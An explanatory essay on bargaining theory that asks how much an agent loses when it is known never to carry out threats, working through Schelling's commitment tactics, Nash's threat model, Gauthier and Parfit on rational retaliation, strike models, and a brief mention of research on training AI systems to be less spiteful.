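# What an agent loses in bargaining when it is known never to carry out threats

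## What does it mean to be known never to carry out threats?

Bargaining theory studies situations in which two or more agents would all gain from a deal but want different terms. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. The terms they reach depend partly on what each agent can do to the other side, its counterpart, if they fail to agree. Agents often make threats, and sometimes carry them out, which harms everyone involved. An agent could try to avoid that harm by never carrying out a threat, but its counterparts may treat it differently once they find out.

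In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) ran a bargain of this kind online with participants in the United States. One player, the proposer, had 10 cents to divide with a stranger, the responder, who separately set the lowest offer she would accept. In the ultimatum game, an offer below her minimum left both players with nothing. In the impunity game, the responder lost her share if the offer was below her minimum, but the proposer kept his and never learned that she had refused. Proposers offered an average of 4.82 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.81 cents in the impunity game, about a fifth less. The proportion who offered an even split fell from 84% to 61%.

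Threat restraint is a lasting disposition never to carry out threats. The objection to it is that an agent known to be restrained cannot coerce anyone, because nobody has reason to fear what it will do. Armed agents, those able and willing to carry out threats, may therefore offer it worse terms than they would offer one another.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton raise the same worry about AI systems in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They want developers to train systems to be less spiteful, and they call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They accept that competitors might offer a system worse deals if they see it as less spiteful, but expect the effect to be fairly small.

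### Threats, warnings and promises

Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) explains the basic terms using the sale of a house. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, the total the two gain by agreeing. If they don't agree, she keeps a house worth £50,000 to her and he keeps his money. These outcomes are their disagreement payoffs.

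Disagreement payoffs limit the price. Suppose that, if the talks fail, Aruna can gain £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan can gain £7,000 by buying another house. She will now take no less than £53,000 and he will pay no more than £63,000, so only £10,000 remains to bargain over. Neither of them has made a threat. When bargainers have made threats and the talks fail, they not only go without a deal but also carry out those threats.

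To threaten is to say that you will harm the other side unless it complies, when you would rather not do so if it refuses. The last condition comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) pointed out that when a firm "threatens" to cut its price if a competitor does, or a country "threatens" to fight if attacked, it may only be telling the other side what it would want to do anyway. He distinguished such statements from announcing an act that one "would have no incentive to perform", such as ramming a car that will not give way or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. In his later book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) suggested the word "warning" for a statement of one's real incentives. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will shoot him is making a threat, but if she says she will call the police, she is giving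 a warning, because she would want to call them anyway.

The other side has little reason to believe a bare threat, so the threatener usually looks for a commitment, which is a step that binds its later choice or penalizes it for backing out, as when a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop. Commitments blur the line between threats and warnings. Once the driver cannot stop, he is telling the truth when he says so, and Schelling noted that announcing a commitment already in place is, in effect, a warning. An agent that claimed to be restrained could abuse this by hiring an enforcer on terms that leave it no power to call him off, then insisting that it was only warning people. A better test is what the agent would want to do without the commitment, and by that test the hired enforcer is still a threat.

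The same test gives an awkward result for agents that enjoy revenge. They would retaliate even if nothing bound them to, so their statements count as warnings, and threat restraint does not limit them. Only a change in what they want, of the kind Macé and colleagues propose, would limit them.

A promise is also a commitment, but one made to the other party, who can hold the promiser to it or release it. Threats depend on promises more than they seem to. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, observes that a threat of punishment will not move people who expect punishment whatever they do. He therefore makes the deterrent value of a threatened punishment proportional to a difference between two probabilities:

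(probability of punishment if provoked) − (probability of punishment if not provoked)

Both probabilities are the potential adversary's estimates. For an agent known to be restrained, both are zero for any punishment that counts as a threat, so the difference is zero too. The agent has lost only the ability to threaten. It can still sign contracts, offer rewards and give warnings, and nobody who complies with its requests needs to worry that it will punish them anyway.

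### What exactly the agent gives up

"Never carrying out threats" could cover harming the other side, refusing a deal that is better than nothing, or retaliating after an attack. An agent might renounce any one of these and keep the others, and the price varies a great deal:

- Harming: if Mohan gives up threatening to break Aruna's windows unless she sells cheaply, he loses the proceeds of extortion and nothing that he could have had in an honest sale.
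- Refusing: if Aruna gives up turning down any price above £50,000, and Mohan knows it, he can offer £50,001 and keep almost the whole surplus.
- Retaliating: if Aruna is known never to pursue a burglar once her goods are beyond recovery, the sale of the house is unaffected, but she may see more burglars.

Some refusals are threats, but many are not. Aruna turns down £49,000 because she would rather have the house. If she turns down £55,000 because another buyer has offered £58,000, she is also doing what she prefers, and telling Mohan so in advance is a warning. But if she has no other buyer and says she will walk away from £55,000, hoping for £60,000, she is making a threat, because walking away would leave them both worse off. As Schelling put it, either party to such a bargain would rather take less than reach no agreement.

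The impunity game took away this power to refuse at the other side's expense. A responder who rejects 2 cents out of 10 in the ultimatum game gives up 2 cents to cost the proposer 8, and a responder who cared only about money would never do it. Real responders do reject low offers, some because they think the offers are unfair and some, as Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara note from earlier experiments, out of spite. Those people may want to refuse, which would make their refusal closer to a warning than a threat. The drop in offers therefore measures what people lose when they cannot hurt the proposer at all, which may be more than they would lose by giving up threats alone.

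Harming and refusing can also be hard to tell apart. The post *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes trade talks as repeated threats from both sides. In its account of extortion, the extorter either lets a default outcome happen or makes a threat, the victim resists or surrenders, and if the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat. Whether an act counts as harm or refusal depends on the default. A strike harms the employer if the default is last year's contract, but it is a refusal to sell labour at the price on offer if the default is no contract. The post argues that settling on some default matters more than finding the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is. An agent that wants to renounce harm but keep the power to refuse would need to make its default clear so that its counterparts know which of the two it has kept.

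Retaliation needs a similar limit. A victim usually wants to fight back while doing so still protects something, so a restrained agent can defend itself. It gives up punishment once the damage is done, when punishing only adds to the damage. Even this is more than some advocates of less aggressive AI systems would give up. Macé and colleagues want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they consider it an open problem to find punishment policies that neither reinforce vengefulness nor leave AI systems incapable of deterrence.

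### Not threatening and not giving in

We can infer little about how an agent will respond to threats from its willingness to make them. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island, each able to see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller" and regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer". He has no bomb and threatens nobody, but he is protected because the threat-fulfiller can see that threats against him will fail.

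A restrained agent is equally harmless whether or not it yields to threats. One that yields is called a dove, after the Hawk-Dove game, a model of contests over a prize. In that game, the dove gives way to a player that fights. The objection to restraint is strongest against doves. An armed agent can raise its demands on a dove until yielding would be as bad for the dove as having the threat carried out. If a restrained agent won't yield, threatening it gains nothing, and the armed agent must then either back down or carry out the threat at a loss to itself.

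Refusing to yield is also dangerous. In Parfit's story, the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow up both himself and the threat-ignorer over a single coconut. If the threat-ignorer acts on his disposition, they both die. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. Schelling says the time to show obstinacy is before the other side has committed itself, because afterwards it only ensures that both lose.

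An agent that has given up refusing deals as well as harming others can be forced to give in to threats. Taken literally, "give me the coconut and I will not blow you up" is a deal that beats being blown up, so an agent that accepts every deal better than the alternative has to hand over the coconut. This makes it a dove, even if it didn't mean to be one. It can avoid this by comparing each deal with what it would have had if nobody had threatened it, and keeping the right to refuse anything worse.

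### Why it matters that others know

Schelling called a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see it. Similarly, an agent that never carries out threats loses no leverage if nobody has noticed its restraint. In the 10-cent experiment, proposers in the ultimatum game could not see the responder's minimum before making an offer, so a responder who had privately decided to accept anything faced the same offers as one who would have refused anything below 5 cents. Offers were lower in the impunity game because every proposer knew from the rules that no responder could hurt him.

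Macé and colleagues rely on this point when they argue that making an AI system less spiteful will seldom worsen the deals it gets. The change can backfire only if it alters what other agents believe. Those agents may know little about what shaped the system's preferences, or may have fixed their own commitments without regard to those preferences. The argument is fair for a training adjustment that outsiders never hear of, but much weaker for an agent that announces its restraint or has a long public record of it. Restraint that goes unnoticed at first may also become known, since anyone who defies the agent and comes to no harm gains some evidence of it.

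Counterparts also judge whether a party will carry out its threats by what kind of party it is. In Schelling's example of an out-of-court settlement after a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen, because everyone can see that it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents. Even a citizen who is willing to go to court may be treated as someone who isn't.

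By showing restraint, the agent hopes to lose less when threats are carried out, by it or against it. Part of this benefit comes whether or not anyone knows about the restraint, because the agent avoids what it would lose by carrying out its own threats. The rest comes only if others know. Myerson points out that adversaries who doubt a state's restraint may think it better to fight now than to be driven into one concession after another. Schelling gives the example of a nation that is close to acquiring an unstoppable surprise-attack weapon and may have reason to renounce it, if it can find a way to do so, before a frightened enemy strikes first.

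Restraint would prevent little harm if every threat worked, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. The losses from conflict come from threats that fail, which can happen when two sides commit to incompatible demands before either hears of the other's, or when one side demands more than the other can concede. Restraint removes only one side's threats. A restrained agent that refuses to yield therefore still suffers some losses from conflict, while a dove avoids most of them by giving the armed agent what it demands.

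## Why does willingness to carry out a threat improve the terms?

A threat can improve an agent's terms because bargaining over a surplus has no natural stopping point. When many divisions would leave both sides better off than no deal, each side concedes only if it thinks the other won't. But each also knows that the other would take a little less rather than lose the deal. At any division they consider, at least one of them would still accept less if it had to.

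Since the value of the deal doesn't settle the terms, Schelling looked at tactics. He was most interested in the tactic of visibly and permanently giving up one's own freedom to retreat. Once a bargainer cannot retreat and its counterpart can see this, the counterpart has to choose between the terms on offer and no deal, and will accept any terms that are better than no deal. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled having the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

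### Binding yourself in a house sale

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He can say that he won't go any higher, but the seller knows what the house is worth to him and has no reason to believe it. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make it true. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he does. Suppose the seller now asks for $17,000. Before the bet, the buyer would have gained $3,000 by agreeing. Now he would lose $2,000:

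$20,000 − $17,000 − $5,000 = −$2,000

The buyer would rather walk away than pay more than $16,000, because above that price his gain from the house is less than the $4,000 he would forfeit under the bet. He can prove this by showing the seller the bet. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than the house, he will sell at that price, and the buyer never has to pay the forfeit. Without the bet, the buyer would have wanted the house at $17,000, so his refusal at that price is a threat, and a restrained agent could not use this tactic.

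The tactic fails if an angry seller keeps the house out of spite. The seller might also offer the third party, who wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, a small sum to cancel the bet. The haggling then starts again. A commitment is therefore stronger when it is hard to undo, as when the US government negotiates under a law that Congress will not meet in time to change.

Schelling then imagined a society in which "cross my heart" is an absolutely binding oath. If everyone can swear it, the first to do so sets the price. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house for that amount, unless the seller has already sworn to take no less than $19,000. In a second version, only members of a cult can bind themselves this way, and everyone knows who they are. A member who buys from a non-member pays $16,000, while a non-member who buys from a member pays $19,000. If the non-member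 protests that $16,000 is his limit, everyone knows he is only bargaining. The house is worth the same to both buyers, so the $3,000 difference comes entirely from who can swear the oath.

This is the basic objection to threat restraint. An agent known to be restrained is like a non-member whom everybody recognises. It loses nothing when it deals with other non-members, so its loss depends on how often it meets members.

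When two members bargain with each other, their oaths can prevent a sale. Suppose they bargain by post, and an oath binds its author as soon as he signs the letter. The buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 before he receives the letter in which the seller has sworn to take no less than $19,000. Neither can back down, so they both lose the sale.

Schelling noted that this risk discourages people from committing themselves. Suppose a buyer who belongs to the cult expects to settle at $17,500 if neither side signs. If he signs, he gains $4,000 when the seller has not signed and nothing when the seller has. If he doesn't sign, he gains $2,500 by ordinary haggling when the seller has not signed and $1,000 when the seller has. The two choices are equally good for him if there is a 60% chance that the seller has signed, and above 60% he does better not to sign.

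A known non-member cannot rely on this caution. A seller dealing with him can swear without fear of stalemate, because the seller knows that no rival oath is coming. For the same reason, sales to non-members don't collapse in this way.

### What a believed threat costs

Threats to harm someone work the same way. Schelling concluded that the more certain an agent is to act if defied, the less likely it is to have to, since nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. The size of the threat doesn't matter as long as people believe it, because nobody suffers from a punishment that never happens. If everyone believed an armed agent's threats and was able to comply, it would get better terms without ever having to carry one out.

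A threat that has failed can no longer serve its purpose, so the agent's only reason to carry it out is its commitment to do so. Both sides would then like to undo the commitment, but they may fail to agree on how, because the agent may prefer one way and the target another.

### Who is the restrained agent being compared with?

Many agents cannot make such threats believable. An unbound agent always does what is best for it at the moment and has no way to commit itself. It would pay $19,000 for the house if the seller had sworn to take no less, and it would not start a ruinous fight after its demands had failed. In a single encounter with someone who knows this, it has no more leverage than a restrained agent. A restrained agent is therefore at a disadvantage in a one-off bargain only compared with agents that have a means of commitment or a reputation to protect in later dealings. Schelling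 thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Most of the ways they try are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available.

This comparison assumes that counterparts know the unbound agent is free to carry out threats. If they are unsure, it can bluff, which an agent known never to carry out threats cannot do.

*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) uses two small games to show how a continuing relationship gives some leverage even to an agent with no binding commitment. In the first game, two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, they get 30 each, but either could get 50 by being aggressive while the other stays friendly. If they play only once, both are aggressive and get 20 each. Playing twice doesn't help, because neither has any reason to be friendly in the last round.

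But suppose the second round is a different game, in which each player does best by matching the other. The players get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. Each can now expect that aggression in the first round will make both of them aggressive in the second. A player who was aggressive in the first round would gain 20 and then lose 30 in the second, so both stay friendly. Since a player who expects aggression in the second round wants to respond with aggression, announcing this response is closer to a warning than a threat, and a restrained agent could announce it too.

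An agent that never carries out threats can still do better than an unbound one if it keeps its promises. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) imagines two farmers whose crops ripen at different times and who would both do better by harvesting together than alone. The farmer with the earlier crop wants help now and offers to return it later, but he is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has been helped he will have nothing to gain by helping back. If he is unbound, his neighbour foresees that he won't return the help, and both harvest alone. A farmer who keeps his word gets the help, whether or not he ever carries out threats.

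### Is it rational to become an agent that fulfils threats?

Philosophers have argued over whether it is rational to become an agent that carries out its threats, and whether it is then rational to carry them out. The objection to restraint does not depend on retaliation being rational, because a counterpart only needs to know what the agent will do. But the dispute does affect whether restraint puts the agent at a disadvantage. If an agent that thinks clearly about its interests cannot be willing to carry out a threat that would leave it worse off, then it loses nothing by giving up threats unless it has some outside means of binding itself.

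Another of Gauthier's farming stories shows the problem. Two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. The farmer at the far end decides to stop contributing, reasoning that the nearer one needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The nearer farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. Suppose that shared upkeep is worth 10 to him, doing all the work himself is worth 6, and a ruined lane is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the threat succeeds, making it and meaning it is worth:

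10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*)

This beats 6 if *p* is above 0.6. At 0.8, the threat is worth 8 on average, so the farmer has good reason to make it. But if the threat fails, he has to choose between 6 and 0.

In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), Gauthier argued that it would be rational for such an agent to choose the 0. MacIntosh, in "Retaliation Rationalized" (1991), reconstructs the argument as follows. An agent sometimes benefits from intending to do something but not from doing it. Forming the intention is rational because the intention is beneficial, and an act is rational if it carries out a rational intention.

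The philosopher David Lewis accepted everything except the last step. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he held that one can consistently approve of the intention and condemn the act, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different things. Parfit similarly argues that a policy of deterrence requires the disposition to retaliate but not the retaliation itself, which is only an unwelcome side effect. Gauthier had argued that an agent whose threat has failed should still carry it out because the expected value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit replies that this explains why she needed to be willing beforehand but gives her no reason to carry out the threat now.

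Lewis and Parfit seem right about this. Having once had a good reason to hope for 10 doesn't make the farmer's choice between 6 and 0 any harder. But their argument does little to help the restrained agent, because they agree with Gauthier that being disposed to carry out threats can benefit an agent.

### Can a rational agent acquire the disposition?

An agent may want to be willing to carry out a threat but be unable to become willing. Kavka (1978) raised the moral form of this problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its enemy would discover a bluff through leaks or spies. The intention would very likely work, and the stakes are so high that the nation is much better off having it. But if an attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because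 retaliating would kill millions of innocent people.

Kavka drew three paradoxes from this case. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. So it may be right for a good agent to try to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education programme that it hopes will make it vengeful. Kavka added that a partly corrupt agent that would in fact retaliate may be wrong to reform, a point that applies directly to giving up threats.

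These conclusions depend on every part of the case. The nation doesn't need the real intention if a bluff would work, and the argument for having it fails if it probably wouldn't deter. Kavka expected few actual cases to meet all his conditions, since bluffing is usually a promising option. His argument does not show that someone haggling over a house should become ruthless. Lewis went further and held that the paradox had nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States practised it.

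Kavka's second paradox has a counterpart in ordinary self-interest, which he illustrated with his toxin puzzle. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* retells it. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by morning you will already have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you know you will see it that way, it is hard to form the intention tonight.

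An agent that cannot become willing to carry out a threat just by deciding to may have other options. Kavka mentions handing control of the punishment to vengeful people, a machine, or one's own altered future self. Lewis argues that implanting an intention means implanting a desire that would move you to act on it. An agent that did this would really want revenge when the time came, so its threats would become warnings.

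Parfit's example of such a method is defensive. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber can see that threats will have no effect on him. Taking the drug was rational, even though it may lead the man to do irrational things, such as burning his own manuscripts. A restrained agent could take the same drug, since it would make him impossible to coerce and would not require him to threaten anyone.

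### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn his earlier defence of carrying out failed threats. His new test compares how an agent's life will go if it keeps a commitment with how it would have gone if the agent had never made one. For the farmer who is leaving for Florida, returning his neighbour's help passes the test. It takes work, but he still ends up better off than if he had made no offer and harvested alone. On Gauthier's view, drinking the toxin also passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither.

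A failed threat does not pass the test, because the farmer gets 0 if he lets the lane go to ruin and would have had 6 if he had never made the threat. Promises differ because an agent has to keep a promise when it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only when it has failed. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent could make sincere promises but seemingly not sincere threats. Such an agent would be much like a restrained one that keeps its word.

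His test also ruled out some useful promises. In a riskier version of the harvest, the farmer offers to return his neighbour's help. If he does so, he has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. That averages 6.4, compared with the 5 he would get without any help. But if he is unlucky, keeping his promise leaves him with 0, so under the test he should break it. His neighbour can work this out. She would get 10 if she helped and he kept his promise, and nothing if he broke it. She refuses because helping would get her 8 on average, and she gets 9 if she doesn't help.

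To allow promises like this, Gauthier judged whole policies instead of single commitments, and that let threats back in. Suppose that the farmer makes ten threats with the same payoffs as the one about the lane. Eight succeed, each gaining him 4 compared with doing the work alone, and two fail, each costing him 6:

(8 × 4) − (2 × 6) = 20

Even after carrying out both failed threats, he is 20 better off than if he had never threatened anyone, so by the revised test he can rationally carry them out. But he could not rationally carry out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would lose him more than the whole policy gains him.

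Parfit had criticised an earlier version of Gauthier's view for counting past benefits in this way, and his objection also applies here. In his example, the islander who ignores threats now faces death over a coconut, but this disposition once saved his life. A rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would soon set him free. A theory that weighs past benefits against present costs implies that he should refuse and die, and Parfit finds no good reason why he should. Similarly, the farmer keeps what he gained from his eight successful threats whatever he does when the next one fails. Carrying out that threat can help him only if it makes people take his later threats more seriously, and an unbound agent would recognise that reason too.

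But the farmer cannot plan to drop his disposition whenever a threat fails, because a neighbour who could see that plan would ignore his threats. The disposition brings better terms only if he cannot easily get rid of it, which is Schelling's original requirement that a bargainer be truly unable to retreat. He must therefore expect to carry out a failed threat now and then, even though doing so brings him only harm.

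A threatener who could not shed his disposition to carry out threats would still gain nothing from people who refuse to yield, such as Parfit's threat-ignorer. Gauthier suggested, without developing the idea, that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resistance, and that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people.

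## How much is lost when both sides know everything about each other?

Bargaining theory usually assumes that people give way whenever yielding is better for them than being harmed, rather than following Gauthier's policy of resistance. On that assumption we can calculate what a threat is worth, and so what an agent loses by giving it up. The method comes from *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), in which the mathematician John Nash added threats to his earlier theory of bargaining.

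In Nash's model, each side knows all of the other's options and how much the other values each outcome. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the model as a game with two stages. First, each side independently chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and these two choices determine the disagreement payoffs. The sides then divide what they have to share, starting from those payoffs.

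Nash's rule picks the terms that maximize the product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus its disagreement payoff. If the sides can pay each other in money, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that an even split can be justified separately by Nash's axioms and by Ariel Rubinstein's later model, in which two people take turns making offers.

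Suppose the two sides have *S* to share if they agree, and get *d*1 and *d*2 if they don't. Agreeing gains them *S* − *d*1 − *d*2 in total, and each takes half of that on top of its disagreement payoff. Side 1 therefore receives:

*d*1 + (*S* − *d*1 − *d*2)/2 = (*S* + *d*1 − *d*2)/2

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. If failing to agree became 10 worse for both sides, neither side's share would change. Side 1 gains by making failure worse for side 2 than for itself, so it chooses its action to make *d*1 − *d*2 as large as possible, while side 2 tries to make it as small as possible. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, treat this as a separate contest in which one side wins whatever the other loses. The value of the contest is the largest difference that side 1 can guarantee whatever side 2 does. Side 1's share is half of *S* plus half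 of this value.

An agent that becomes restrained removes its harmful options from the contest, and its share falls by half of whatever the contest loses in value:

price of restraint = (value with the harmful options − value without them)/2

Kohlberg and Neyman give a small example in which two players have 6 to share. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 can take 5 and leave 1, or take 4 and leave 2. Player 1 can instead leave both with nothing. That threat brings the value of the contest, measured as player 1's payoff minus player 2's, to 0, so each player gets 3. Without it, player 2 would choose to leave player 1 with 1, the value would be −4, and player 1 would get only 1. Player 1 therefore loses 2 by giving up the threat. If carrying it out left player 1 with −1 instead of 0, the threat would be weaker. Player 1 would get 2.5 with it, and would lose 1.5 by giving it up.

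In Nash's bargaining model, an agent can never gain from being known never to carry out threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out his axiom that restricting a player's strategies cannot make the game worth more to that player. This is consistent with Schelling's example of a house buyer who profited by making a bet that kept him from backing down, because the bet gave him a power to commit that both sides in Nash's model already have. Each side can bind itself to any action if the talks fail, so losing an option only narrows its choice. Nash's rule sets the terms of the deal, so neither side can bind itself to a price.

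### Harm of 30 at a cost of 10

Suppose two sides have 100 to share and get nothing if they part peacefully. Each can also inflict harm of 30 on the other, at a cost to itself of 10. The split depends on who is able to threaten:

| Who can threaten | Side 1 if talks fail | Side 2 if talks fail | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| Both | −40 | −40 | 50–50 |
| Only side 1 | −10 | −30 | 60–40 |
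| Only side 2 | −30 | −10 | 40–60 |

If only side 1 can threaten, its disagreement payoff is 20 higher than the restrained side's, so it gets (100 + 20)/2 = 60 and the restrained side gets 40. If both can threaten, each would lose 30 from the other's attack and 10 from its own, so their disagreement payoffs are equal and each gets 50.

Restraint costs 10 in either case. Against an unarmed counterpart, the agent gets 50 when it could have had 60. Against an armed one, it gets 40 when it could have had 50. In general, the loss is:

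(harm − own cost)/2

The agent loses nothing if carrying out a threat would hurt it more than the other side, because it would not make such a threat anyway. For example, if an attack did 30 of harm to the other side and 35 to the agent, threatening it would lower the agent's share to 47.5.

The loss doesn't depend on the size of the deal. With 1,000 to share, the restrained side would lose 10, or 1% of the total. With 20 to share, an armed counterpart would take everything. With nothing to share, the restrained side would hand over 10 to be left alone, because losing 10 is better than suffering 30.

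In all of these cases, both sides know exactly what they would lose if the talks failed, so they always agree and nobody carries out a threat. The restrained agent gives up 10 and gets nothing in return, so the objection to restraint is strongest here. Restraint could start to make up for that loss only if the talks sometimes broke down.

An agent can lose much more by giving up threats if it is able to hurt many people at once. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) extended Nash's method to any number of players and applied it to an official whose approval everyone needs. Everyone, including the official, gets 1 if the official approves and 0 otherwise. With only one other person, a refusal would hurt both equally, so the official has no leverage and each gets 1. With three others, the official gets 1.5 and they get about 0.83 each. In a group of 100,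 the official gets 25.5, about a quarter of the total. An official who could never refuse would get 1, like everyone else.

Punishment can remove most of this advantage. If the official expects a penalty for refusing equal to a fraction *c* of the output lost, Kohlberg and Neyman find that in a large group the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². A penalty of half the lost output would cut the official's share from 25% to about 6%.

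### How far to trust these figures

Nash's method depends on some strong assumptions. One, which *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) also points out, is that the sides can pay each other. An armed agent cannot collect its extra 10 from someone who has no way to pay it.

A more serious problem is that Nash's threats require commitment. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that they may be the wrong starting point for bargains between people, who often cannot commit. Ordinary equilibrium analysis, which assumes no commitment, gives player 1 a payoff of only 1 in Kohlberg and Neyman's example, the same as a restrained agent would get.

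In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to two sides that interact repeatedly and can sign binding contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's original game. Each side can keep hurting the other until they sign, without waiting for the talks to fail.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* also objects to measuring the gains from agreement against a baseline created by a threat. The figures above use such a baseline, because they treat −30 as what the restrained side will get if it refuses.

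### Giving up refusal as well

The restrained side in the example can still refuse offers that give it less than half of the gains from agreement. An agent that accepts anything better than no deal cannot hold out for a larger share. In the ultimatum game, if the smallest possible offer is 1 cent out of 10, a responder known never to refuse gets 1 cent.

A responder who is free to refuse but cares only about money would also accept 1 cent. But if she could visibly commit to refusing anything below 9 cents, the proposer would do best to offer 9 and keep 1. Compared with a responder who can make that commitment, an agent that cannot refuse loses 8 of the 10 cents.

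Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020) model pay talks as this kind of bargaining in *Why Are There Strikes?*. The union makes an offer, and the firm accepts any share that leaves it at least as well off as a strike would. The side that can only say yes or no gets its disagreement payoff and none of the gains from agreeing.

Giving up both harming and refusing is therefore much worse than giving up harming alone. With 100 to share, an agent that renounces only harming gets 40 from an armed counterpart. If it also accepts every offer better than being harmed, it will accept anything above −30, so the armed counterpart can take the whole 100 and demand almost 30 more. An unarmed counterpart could take nearly all of the 100, but no more.

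In most bargains, though, saying no doesn't end the talks. Rubinstein's model of alternating offers shows how much difference this makes. Each side has a discount factor, which is the value today of getting 1 in the next round. If δ1 and δ2 are the discount factors of the side that makes the first offer and of the other side, the first side receives this share, as Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2012), in *Wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time under exogenous strike decisions*, set out:

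(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the side that makes the first offer gets 52.6 out of 100 and the responder gets 47.4. The responder can insist on 47.4 because she can wait a round, make her own offer and get 52.6, which is worth 47.4 to her now. She would rather wait than take any less, so a restrained agent could refuse a lower offer in the same way.

In the same model, being able to walk away improves an agent's terms only if it would get more by leaving than from the deal it would reach anyway. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky set out this result, called the outside-option principle, in 1986. In Muthoo's house sale, suppose Aruna and Mohan would settle at about £60,000, halfway between her minimum and his maximum. An offer of £58,000 from another buyer makes no difference, because Mohan knows she would rather have £60,000 than leave. But if the other buyer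 offers £63,000, Mohan has to match it, and the price rises to £63,000 but no further.

The disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula are what each side gets while the dispute goes on. Aruna would get the £58,000 by selling to someone else, which would end the dispute, so it is not a disagreement payoff. Treating it as one would mistakenly give a price of £64,000.

Restraint doesn't affect outside options of this kind, but the principle also limits what an armed agent can gain from a threat. An attack that ends the talks is another way of walking away, and a poor one. In the example, the armed side would lose 10 instead of getting a deal worth about 50. Its threat is therefore empty, and the split stays close to even, unless it has bound itself to attack or can hurt the other side while the talks continue.

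### Unions that may strike and unions that never do

A strike hurts the other side while talks continue. Two models of pay bargaining add strikes to Rubinstein's alternating-offers model. Haller and Holden (1990), in *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining*, assume that the union and the firm have the same discount factor, while Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, allow their discount factors to differ.

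In both models, an old contract has come up for renegotiation. Suppose there is 100 to divide in each period and the old contract gives the union a wage of *w*. The two sides take turns proposing a new wage. Whenever one side rejects a proposal, the union decides whether to strike for that period. If it strikes, both sides get nothing for that period; otherwise, work continues under the old contract.

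A union that never strikes keeps the old wage, *w*. The firm can reject every proposal and keep paying *w* forever. It has no reason to offer more, because better terms for one side are worse for the other and the union can't make the firm worse off for waiting.

A union that may strike can get anything from the old wage up to a maximum. If it is no more patient than the firm, and its strikes are credible, Ozkardas and Rusinowska (2014), in *On equilibrium payoffs in wage bargaining with discount rates varying in time*, give the maximum as follows, with δu and δf as the discount factors of the union and the firm:

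*w* + (100 − *w*) × (1 − δf)/(1 − δuδf)

In *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Houba and Wen (2007) worked out the limits for all discount factors, including cases where the union is more patient than the firm.

To reach the maximum, the union strikes whenever the firm rejects its proposal but keeps working when it rejects the firm's. Refusing is then expensive for the firm and cheap for the union. A union that had to strike at every disagreement would lose this advantage, because it would also go without pay each time it turned down an offer. It would get the same share as in Rubinstein's model, whatever the old wage was. With both discount factors at 0.9, the results are:

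| Old wage | Union never strikes | Union strikes at every disagreement | Most a union can get if free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 52.6 | 66.8 |
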